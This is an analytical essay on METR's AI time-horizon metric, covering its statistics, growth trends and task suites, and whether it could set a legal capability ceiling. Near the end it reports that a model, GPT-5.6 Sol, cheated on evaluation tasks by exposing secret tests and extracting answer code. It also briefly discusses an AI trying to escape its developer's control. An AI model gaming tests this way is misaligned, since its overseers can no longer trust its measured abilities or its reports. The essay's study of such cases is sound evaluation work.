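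They can also divide the work. In Ord's model, an agent with a 10-hour half-life has a one in sixteen chance of finishing a 40-hour job on its own. If a person checks the result after every ten hours' worth of work and reruns any stage that failed, each stage takes two runs on average, so the whole job takes eight on average. Zhao's arithmetic experiment suggests that splitting could help even more, because the model did better on the same steps when given them separately. The 50% horizon describes an agent working without such help, so a limit based on it would understate what a patient person could get from the same model.

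Other dangers leave less room for retries. If an AI tried to escape its developer's control and failed, the developer would probably notice and could shut it down, so the AI's chance of succeeding the first time would matter more than its chance of succeeding eventually. That is still a weak reason to use a 99 percent success rate in a ceiling, because few legislators would knowingly permit an AI with a 50 percent chance of escaping.

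Employers, unlike attackers, often need AI to be highly reliable. If an AI gets one in five of a company's payrolls wrong, someone has to check them all. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, argues that the horizon depends strongly on how much reliability a job requires, which helps explain why AI hasn't taken over many short tasks. Kwa thinks some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

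Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that estimated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If luck alone decided each run, it would be nearly eight times shorter on a curve as steep as GPT-5's. The actual drop is smaller because the agents mostly either can do a given task or can't. A high success rate would be the natural choice for a law that licenses AI to work unsupervised in places such as hospitals, if anyone could measure it. A limit on dangerous ability calls for a success rate of 50% or lower.

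### The March 2026 correction

Even at 50 percent, the horizon depends on how METR fits the curve. Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly made every curve too shallow by penalizing steep ones, as Barry explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop small samples from producing extreme results.

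When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a shallow curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, so the strongest models' 50% horizons were too long. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. The weakest models' 50% horizons had been too short, and so had the 80% horizons of all models.

If a change in measurement cut a model's time horizon by 20 percent, from 15 hours to 12, the model would become legal under a 13-hour limit. A statute would need a rule for what happens to past decisions when the measurement changes.

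Barry also found another weakness in the method: doing better on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. He took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a corrected 50% horizon of 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks can lengthen a model's measured time horizon, because METR's formula treats such failures as nearly impossible. The fitted curve can make them less improbable only by being shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. A developer close to a legal limit could therefore lower its model's measured horizon by making the model more reliable at trivial tasks, which would allow a steeper curve. A rival's model that was equally good at long tasks but less reliable at short ones might be banned.

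Failures on long tasks can also distort the result. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved nearly 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down.

Barry tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's method and a longer 80% one. Barry then hid one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the hidden results. METR's formula predicted best when all models shared a single steepness, which keeps one model's odd failures on easy tasks from flattening its curve. Several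 others, including Hamilton's, did about as well as METR's original.

Random errors in the human times also flatten the curve by mixing easier and harder tasks at each recorded length. Barry roughly estimated that removing these errors would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though he warned against relying on those numbers. All these alternatives fall within METR's published confidence interval, but the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that almost any estimate would.

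### Tenfold steps of unequal size

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian's findings contradict this, because the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 to 300.

Fithian and Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at Berkeley, estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They used one flexible curve for all the AIs and required only that it never turn downward. Their fuller version also estimated each task's own difficulty from which AIs solved it, much as exam designers work out which questions are hard. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve was nearly flat, so a typical 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical 3-minute one.

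The flexible curve predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's approach on all 12 measures, although the advantage came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those AIs' horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. An AI whose horizon nearly quadrupled, from 4 minutes to 15, had improved only slightly. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincided.

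A ceiling of 10 minutes would therefore have been a bad idea, because it would have separated models of nearly equal ability. Nobody now proposes a limit that low, and the flat stretch has little effect on models with horizons of many hours. But another flat stretch among longer tasks would matter for a future law. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why new, longer tasks should continue the straight line, and they drew a hypothetical curve that bends again beyond one day. METR's usual check of the fit would not reveal such a bend, but Fithian and Nguyen's plots of difficulty against human time would.

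They also calculated an ability score for each AI directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well but convert it into human time less reliably. A ceiling depends on both the measure and the conversion, because it has to rank the models and set the limit in hours.

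Suppose a parliament set the limit at 40 hours, longer than any task in TH1.1. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 300 hours, a modest improvement could move a model's horizon from well under the limit to far above it, leaving a regulator almost no warning. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, models could become much more capable while their horizons stayed just below 40 hours.

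## How fast have time horizons grown, and how long would a fixed limit last?

The faster AI improves, the less warning a regulator gets. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By November 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the longest horizon grew 72,000-fold, or about 16 doublings, in less than eight years.

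The table lists some of the models that had the longest time horizon on record when they came out. GPT-2's figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's from Cotra, and the rest from METR. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, TH1 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
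| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

Only the last row reflects the March 2026 correction to METR's curve fitting. METR had first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. The correction would also slightly lower the figures for the other recent models in the last column.

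The record then has a gap. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 had no published horizon, and there were no reliable figures for the strongest models until TH2 on November 20. Faisal, citing The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can now finish about a week's work.

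At the recent pace, time horizons more than triple in six months. If a 30-hour limit had been in force that summer, developers might have crossed it while the regulator had no test that could prove they had.

### Why the doubling time depends on the years

Growth is exponential if the horizon always takes the same time to double. METR checks this by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line:

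$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{T}$$

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the number of days since a starting date, *a* sets the level of the line at that date, and *T* is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated *T* at 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The well-known figure of seven months comes from this estimate.

METR has since calculated the doubling time for three periods, all ending with the models of late 2025:

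| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest pre-2023 models on the new suite, so the first row of the TH1.1 column uses their old horizons. The two suites give different trends for the later periods, probably because the new tasks have a different mix of difficulty.

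The choice of years matters even more than the choice of suite, because progress sped up. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the horizon doubled about seven times in 49 months, or once every 6.7 months. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, it doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months. A trend line through the whole record averages the slow years with the fast ones, so it describes the past seven years fairly well but understates the current growth rate.

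A short period has the opposite problem, because it contains few models and a single release can change the slope of the fitted line. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published two weeks after GPT-5 came out, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. METR's later figure for the two years together, on the same suite, was 109 days. That figure could include Opus 4.5, whose TH1 horizon was twice GPT-5's.

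The November 2026 update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which falls between METR's last two TH1.1 figures. That is nearly twice as fast as the original paper's trend, which had a doubling time of seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both say horizons doubled every four months on the original chart, which makes the pace look almost unchanged, but four months is roughly what METR found in January 2026 for models since 2023.

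### Three views of the curve

To predict when AI will reach a limit, a legislator has to assume that time horizons will keep following a particular growth pattern. METR defends exponential growth mainly by ruling out alternatives. Linear growth, which would add the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth, which would make horizons infinite at a definite date, both fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much worse than exponential growth.

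METR also rejects the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. It sees no sign of leveling off, and without one it can't estimate the maximum from the data, because small changes in the early points would change the prediction enormously.

This is good evidence for exponential growth over six years, but the comparison ends just as the pace was changing. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 lay above their trend line, by a gap that chance would produce only about six times in a thousand. With only a dozen or so models, a later switch from one steady growth rate to a faster one looks much like growth that accelerates continuously. Moss, whose estimates of the 80% horizon METR disputed, argued in the same essay that the data are not enough to tell such trajectories apart.

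The best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In August 2025, a commenter under tdo's post about GPT-5 pointed out that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The forecast proved too high, since even Opus 4.6, released the following February, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

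That counts against one particular curve. The general idea has better support from Cotra's argument about how people organize long projects. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. A month's work divides more easily, and companies nearly always divide projects that take years. Cotra suspects that many huge software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

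If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might not need any new ability to do much longer ones. Some copies could divide up the project and keep records while others did the work. Horizons would then rise very quickly once they passed a few weeks, and a 2,000-hour limit would last barely longer than a 200-hour one. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. She thinks it might still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, but says it isn't clear how far it will go.

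Growth could also accelerate because AI helps build its successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

Other forecasters expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. They attribute much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies at first used little computing power for it, so they could increase that amount quickly. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a company's training compute, the company can increase that share 50-fold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches half, it can only double before the company needs more computing power. On this view, growth should then slow back toward one doubling of the time horizon every seven months.

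The early evidence for such an effect was mixed. ryan_greenblatt had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The actual horizon that month was just over two hours. Progress that year had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Six months later, Opus 4.6 comfortably passed eight hours.

Even if the slowdown comes, horizons would still reach a fixed limit sooner because of the fast years. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about 11 times as long as they would have been if they had doubled every seven months. That difference remains if growth later returns to the old pace.

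### What happened in 2026

The three views can be compared with what followed. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when it came out in late November 2025. From there, the published doubling times lead to very different horizons for November 20, 2026:

- 17 hours at one doubling every 207 days
- 34 hours at one every 131 days
- 83 hours at one every 89 days

The reported horizon of about 40 hours is closest to the middle projection, a steady exponential at roughly the pace since 2023. If the old pace had returned early in the year, the best models would have had less than half that horizon. If the doubling time had kept shrinking below 89 days, horizons would have passed 83 hours.

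The comparison is rough, though, because "about a working week" is a loose figure and TH2 relies mostly on estimated human times. The starting point is also uncertain. If Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 12 hours, the top of its interval, even the old pace of doubling every seven months would have reached 40 hours by November. The doubling time in METR's own update is better evidence against a slowdown because it doesn't depend on only two models.

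*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the pace by comparing forecasts with data that OpenAI published about work inside the company. The length of task that AI could do there at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from real work, which METR's suites only approximate. They are a reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will do in offices, but much less of a reason to expect a legal limit to last longer, because a court would go by the test named in the statute.

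Cotra made the most useful forecast for judging how well these horizons can be extrapolated. On January 14, 2026, she predicted the longest 50% horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

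She withdrew the forecast on March 5. Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and although that estimate was rough, she found the results behind it hard to dismiss. The model solved 14 of 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

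If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours in late November becomes about 52 by the end of December. Cotra's January median would then be too low by a factor of about two, and her March guess too high by about the same factor. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair, because she was thinking of tasks like those in the older suite. Still, Cotra, an AI forecasting specialist who joined METR between the two predictions, more than quadrupled her estimate within eight weeks, largely because of one model.

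The original paper's forecast now looks less accurate. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and predicted that AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From 40 hours in November 2026, AI would reach one month around the middle of 2027 at the recent pace, and in early 2028 even at the old pace. A parliament that chose a one-month limit based on the paper would have expected at least three years to prepare, but would probably have had little more than two.

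### How long a limit lasts

A fixed limit lasts until the best new model would reach it if developers carried on as before. With steady exponential growth, that time is

$$\text{time} = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{L}{h}\right)$$

where *L* is the limit, *h* is the longest horizon today and *T* is the doubling time. The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the two. From 40 hours to 160 is two doublings, which take 7.2 months at 3.6 months each.

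| Limit | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 160 hours | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 500 hours | 3.6 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 months | 39 months |

A limit of one working year, or roughly 2,000 hours, would be 50 times today's longest horizon, but it would last less than two years at the recent pace. Each tenfold increase in the limit would add only one more year. For a limit to last five years, a parliament would have to set it at about four million hours, which is 2,000 years of one person's work. At the old pace, about 15,000 hours would be enough, but nobody could time people on tasks of that length either.

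The higher limits may not correspond to real tasks, since METR doesn't count easily divided work as one long task. If Cotra is right that most very long projects can be divided this way, testers may find few 2,000-hour tasks that qualify for a suite.

Choosing a stricter success rate doesn't slow the growth of time horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, practically the same as 50% horizons. A limit on the 80% horizon would therefore start from a lower number but last for the same number of doublings, as long as both horizons kept growing at the same rate.

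Supporters of a capability ceiling want it to constrain developers, so it is not necessarily a fault if developers would soon reach it. But governments work slowly. If countries took two years to negotiate a treaty, the longest horizon would grow from 40 hours to about 4,000 at the recent pace, or to about 430 at the old one. A 160-hour limit that seemed generous at the first meeting would outlaw existing models by the time it took effect. Negotiators would then have to raise the limit or order companies to withdraw products that people already used.

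Errors in the starting point also matter more when a limit lasts such a short time. A 160-hour limit would last only seven months, but if the starting point were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, it could last three months or more than eleven.

### Jumping over the line

The formula assumes smooth growth, but horizons grow unevenly from one model release to the next. GPT-4's November 2023 version had almost the same horizon under TH1.1 as the March version. In 2025, o3 came out less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had twice the horizon. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon about 2.4 times as long.

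Suppose the law sets a limit of 80 hours when the best model has a horizon of 40 hours. If the developer's next model improves as much as Opus 4.6 did, it will have a horizon of 96 hours. Neither the company nor the regulator would have seen a model close to the limit first, and the company would already have built a prohibited model by the time anyone tested it.

Some of the jump to Opus 4.6 may be noise, since the bottom of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. But a regulator can't count on that, particularly when the model solved so many of the longest tasks. Public releases also leave out the versions that a company trains in between. A developer could test those versions and stop sooner, so it partly controls the size of the jump.

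If a law lets developers decide how large a step each new model takes, it needs a safety margin below the limit, and the margin has to be a ratio. At the recent pace, a fixed margin of 20 hours would cover only three weeks of growth, from 140 hours to 160. The step to Opus 4.6 multiplied the time horizon by 2.4, so to leave room for another like it, a developer would have to stop and seek permission at 160 divided by 2.4, or about 67 hours. The best models would go from 40 hours to 67 in less than three months, and would reach the 160-hour limit in seven.

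Measurement uncertainty calls for a larger margin. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval under TH1.1 was 2.3 times its estimated horizon. If the intervals for future models were equally wide, a regulator who wanted to be confident that the next model would stay below 160 hours would also have to divide the 67 hours by 2.3. That gives 29 hours, which the best models have already passed.

Testing delays add little by comparison. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, and horizons grow by about 9 percent in two weeks at the recent pace. A regulator would gain far more from narrower confidence intervals and from tests during training than from faster testing. Without those improvements, a regulator who wanted to keep AI horizons from exceeding a month of human work would have to set the limit for developers at less than a week.

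## How far does the number depend on which tasks are in the test?

In January 2026, five months after GPT-5 came out, METR's estimate of its time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. The model was the same, but METR had revised its task suite, and GPT-5 did better on the new suite than on the old one. A legislator who sets a limit in hours would want to know how large such changes can be, and whether anything stays the same when the tasks change.

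### What is in the suites

TH1 drew its 170 tasks from three places. METR wrote 66 small software tasks for the original study, each of which takes a person seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a larger METR collection whose tasks take from about a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are the eight-hour research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, for which METR set pass marks from human scores. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

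Each task has to make sense to someone who has never seen the project. A program also has to be able to check the result, because METR runs each model about a thousand times and grading by hand would take its staff months. This requirement excludes a lot of ordinary work. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have aims that no algorithm can score. METR doesn't claim that an AI with a two-hour horizon can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours.

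The suite also has very few tasks at some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* reports that TH1 had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on these six lowered its curve. The post speculates that Anthropic had been wary of teaching its model to hack, since attackers can use the same skills. Whatever the reason, with so few tasks in that range, a weakness in one subject would be enough to lower a model's curve.

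The author advised developers who wanted a longer horizon to train on cybersecurity contests, because HCAST's published descriptions reveal what the tasks are about. Under a capability ceiling, a developer could instead leave those contests out of the training and get a shorter horizon for a model that was just as good at everything else.

### The same models on a revised suite

To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 of those it kept. The other 102 stayed the same, so more than half of the new suite was new or altered. METR was not trying to make the test easier or harder. The added tasks all came from HCAST and had passed its quality checks only after the original study. METR removed or altered tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them.

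When METR updated the suite, the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35 percent and that of the November 2023 version by 57 percent, while o3's rose by 29 percent, GPT-5's by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. METR says such shifts naturally result from updating the suite without rigid rules for selecting tasks. The pattern would make sense if, for their length, the added short tasks were hard for AI and the added long tasks were easy.

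No single factor converts time horizons on the old task suite (TH1) into horizons on the new one (TH1.1), because weak models' horizons got shorter and strong models' got longer. The factor is 0.42 for the later GPT-4 and 1.55 for GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on TH1 and 61 times as long on TH1.1.

The ranking was much more stable. The seven models with figures for both suites in METR's comparison come in the same order on each. This supports the idea of a law that forbids any model more capable than a named one. But such a law could not safely set its limit at a multiple of the named model's horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's on the old suite and 1.8 times on the new one, so a limit of 1.6 times o3's horizon would have permitted GPT-5 in 2025 and forbidden it in 2026.

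METR also replaced the software that runs its tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks. To check the software's effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, and each model's horizon was almost the same with either. METR attributed a relatively small share of the changes to the software, and most of them to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

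GPT-5 was not one of the five models, so luck may account for part of its 55 percent. That would not help a court much, because Sonnet 4.5 gained a third on identical tasks, which is enough to put a model over a legal limit.

### GPT-5 under a three-hour limit

Suppose a law had banned AI with a 50% horizon above three hours. In August 2025, OpenAI could have legally released GPT-5, which had a measured horizon of 138 minutes. In January 2026, the same model would have been over the limit, because METR had changed its test and now measured the horizon at 214 minutes. Courts generally don't punish people for something that was lawful when they did it, so OpenAI would probably have been safe from prosecution for building the model. But a capability ceiling also covers running AI, so the company might have had to withdraw a product already in wide use.

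Using the confidence intervals could keep a model's legal status from depending on the version of the test. METR gave GPT-5 a range of 68 to 281 minutes on TH1 and 117 to 480 minutes on the revised suite, TH1.1, and both ranges include the three-hour limit. GPT-5 would therefore have been legal on both suites if the state had to show that the whole interval lay above the limit, and illegal on both if the company had to show that the whole interval lay below it.

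The drawback is that the limit applied in practice can differ widely from the one written in the law. GPT-5's interval on TH1.1 ran from 0.55 to 2.2 times the estimate. With intervals of that width and a legal limit of three hours, a state that bore the burden of proof could act against a model only once its estimated horizon reached about five and a half hours, while a company that bore the burden would have to keep its model's estimate below 80 minutes.

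### Levels that differ by field

TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks and cover the same few fields. Much larger differences appear when the tasks come from other fields. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving cars. Time horizons in these fields had also grown roughly exponentially, generally at rates similar to the original trend of one doubling every seven months.

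Horizons differed more than a hundredfold between the highest and lowest fields. On many tests of reasoning and coding, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of an hour or more. When they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, as a person does, the horizon was about two minutes, although METR thought that poor tools might be partly to blame. These figures are rougher than METR's own, because other people's benchmarks seldom record how long each problem takes a human. Even a large error in the human times would leave a wide gap, though, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

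The growth rate also varied between tasks. Horizons on mathematics contests had grown about fiftyfold in a year, or one doubling about every two months, while Tesla's self-driving system had improved about sixfold in three years, or one doubling about every 14 months.

A model might have a 60-minute horizon on coding tasks and a two-minute horizon on screen-and-mouse tasks. If a suite contained equal numbers of both kinds at every length, and the model's success rate fell equally steeply with task length on both, the combined horizon would be the geometric mean of the two, about 11 minutes. A larger share of coding tasks would make it longer. Each number would be correct for its own suite, but the people who chose the mix of tasks would have determined the result.

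A hundredfold gap between fields is between six and seven doublings. If both fields advanced at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the same limit would take effect in one field two years before the other.

Tests within a single field can also give different results. Horizons doubled about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's own tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working without them. It also cautions that the older WeirdML results cover only about a year, so a change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

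The three measures that sped up also all involve work that a computer can check quickly, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks, and METR selects tasks that can be checked in the same way. Its suites therefore sample the kind of work on which current training methods are most effective, so a horizon measured on them probably overstates what the same model can do elsewhere.

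### Running out of hard tasks

Even within the fields it covers, a task suite can't measure the time horizon of a model that succeeds at nearly all its tasks. METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, so that the 50 percent point falls between them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the original study, reports that the models of the time succeeded on nearly every task that took people less than four minutes and on fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours, and the suite had plenty of tasks in between to locate the horizon.

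A year later, most of that range had become easy for Claude Opus 4.6. It succeeded 94 percent of the time on tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour long, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about METR's benchmark. The suite had 82 tasks shorter than four minutes, more than a third of the total, and the model's 98 percent score on them added almost no information about its horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

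When METR introduced TH1.1 at the end of January 2026, it warned that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Doubling the number of long tasks had lowered the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours came on May 8, little more than three months after the release.

The LessWrong post asked why METR, which has money, did not add more tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) agreed that METR needed longer tasks. These are hard to add, partly because people must be paid to spend a week on each one. Somebody also first has to invent a week's work that can't be divided among several people, build the computing environment for it, and write a scoring program that accepts every good solution and rejects every shortcut. This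 is hard to get right even for short tasks. METR removed or redefined 55 of its original 170 tasks after it had published results from them.

A test needs enough hard tasks to find the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of the hardest software tasks available, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably, partly because it had seen the model make mistakes such as misreading subtle instructions. It described the results as consistent with a model roughly on trend. Anthropic had provided a little extra evidence that pointed the same way.

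This is a sensible way to assess risk under time pressure, but it would be weak evidence in a trial over a 40-hour limit. A saturated suite can show that a model's horizon is longer than some figure, but it can't set an upper bound. A company could not use it to prove that a legal model was under the limit, and a prosecutor could not use it to prove that an illegal one was over.

Later that month METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On TH1.1, METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not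 do, while counting them as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Under a legal ceiling, counting them as failures would also make a model look safer because it was caught cheating.

### TH2 and the tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues published the results of TH2 on November 20, 2026, nearly ten months after TH1.1. At the recent pace, horizons grow more than sixfold in that time, so each new suite needs much longer tasks than the last. With the longer tasks in TH2, METR could again estimate the horizons of the best models. The report also focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research, and its title says that these are "getting harder to measure".

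METR had already begun to widen its tests. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about concepts, using a collection of arguments that people had rated. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, but a regulator enforcing a ceiling would need an evaluation that verifies compliance.

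TH2 includes tasks whose success can't be checked automatically. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than the standard a design would have to meet for METR to adopt it.

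In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used the same collection of rated arguments that METR had used on Opus 5.5. If the scoring rewards agreement with human raters, a model with better judgment than the raters would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

So the best models could complete about a week of work when a program could check the result, but none designed an evaluation that METR wanted to use. Choosing a research direction is also hard to check, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. This makes it hard to train or test a model on such choices.

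According to Faisal, METR acknowledges that the suite has few judgment tasks, which makes future progress on them hard to predict. Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, called the more creative evaluations a welcome change. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought that understanding this more fully would take much more work.

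These results are hard to use in a legal ceiling because they aren't measured in hours. METR's staff graded the evaluation designs against a bar, and no formula converts "borderline above the bar" into a length of human work. A model could get much better at choosing and designing research while its time horizon stayed the same. If legislators wanted to cover that ability, they would have to write a second limit, and courts would have to accept the graders' opinions.

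### A property of the model or a score on a suite

METR defines the 50% horizon as the length of task "in our suite" that a model would complete with 50 percent confidence. Taken literally, the horizon describes how a model performs on a particular collection of tasks, and a different collection gives a different horizon. Lewis makes the more general point that every measure of AI capability measures something related to capability but clearly not identical with it.

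In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark is not designed well enough for the importance people now attach to it, and quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best available. Both claims may be true. METR built the suite to track the progress of AI agents, and for that purpose it matters little if GPT-5's time horizon changes by an hour between versions of the suite.

A law based on a score from a named test can work well. The European Union's binding limits on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, which took effect in 2012, at first relied on a laboratory driving cycle that was gentler than real driving. When regulators introduced a more realistic cycle in 2017, the official emissions of many cars rose although the cars were the same, and for some years officials used computer simulations to convert the new results to the old scale. This would be harder to do with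 a time horizon. The old driving cycle lasted for decades, whereas TH1.1 could not reliably measure the best models after three months, and METR's old and new hours have no common conversion factor.

A statute could specify a fixed suite of tasks. The limit would then be clear until models became too capable for the tasks to measure or developers learned what the tasks were. The statute could instead refer to whatever suite METR currently uses. That would keep the test useful, but it would let a private organization change the criminal law by adding tasks. Under the three-hour limit, METR would have unintentionally made GPT-5 illegal this way.

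If a statute didn't name a task suite, its limit would have no definite meaning. If the limit were 30 minutes and a model could do hour-long coding tasks but only two-minute tasks with a screen and mouse, its legality would depend on which kind of task the prosecutor chose to test.

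## Does a long time horizon mean an AI can do real work of that length?

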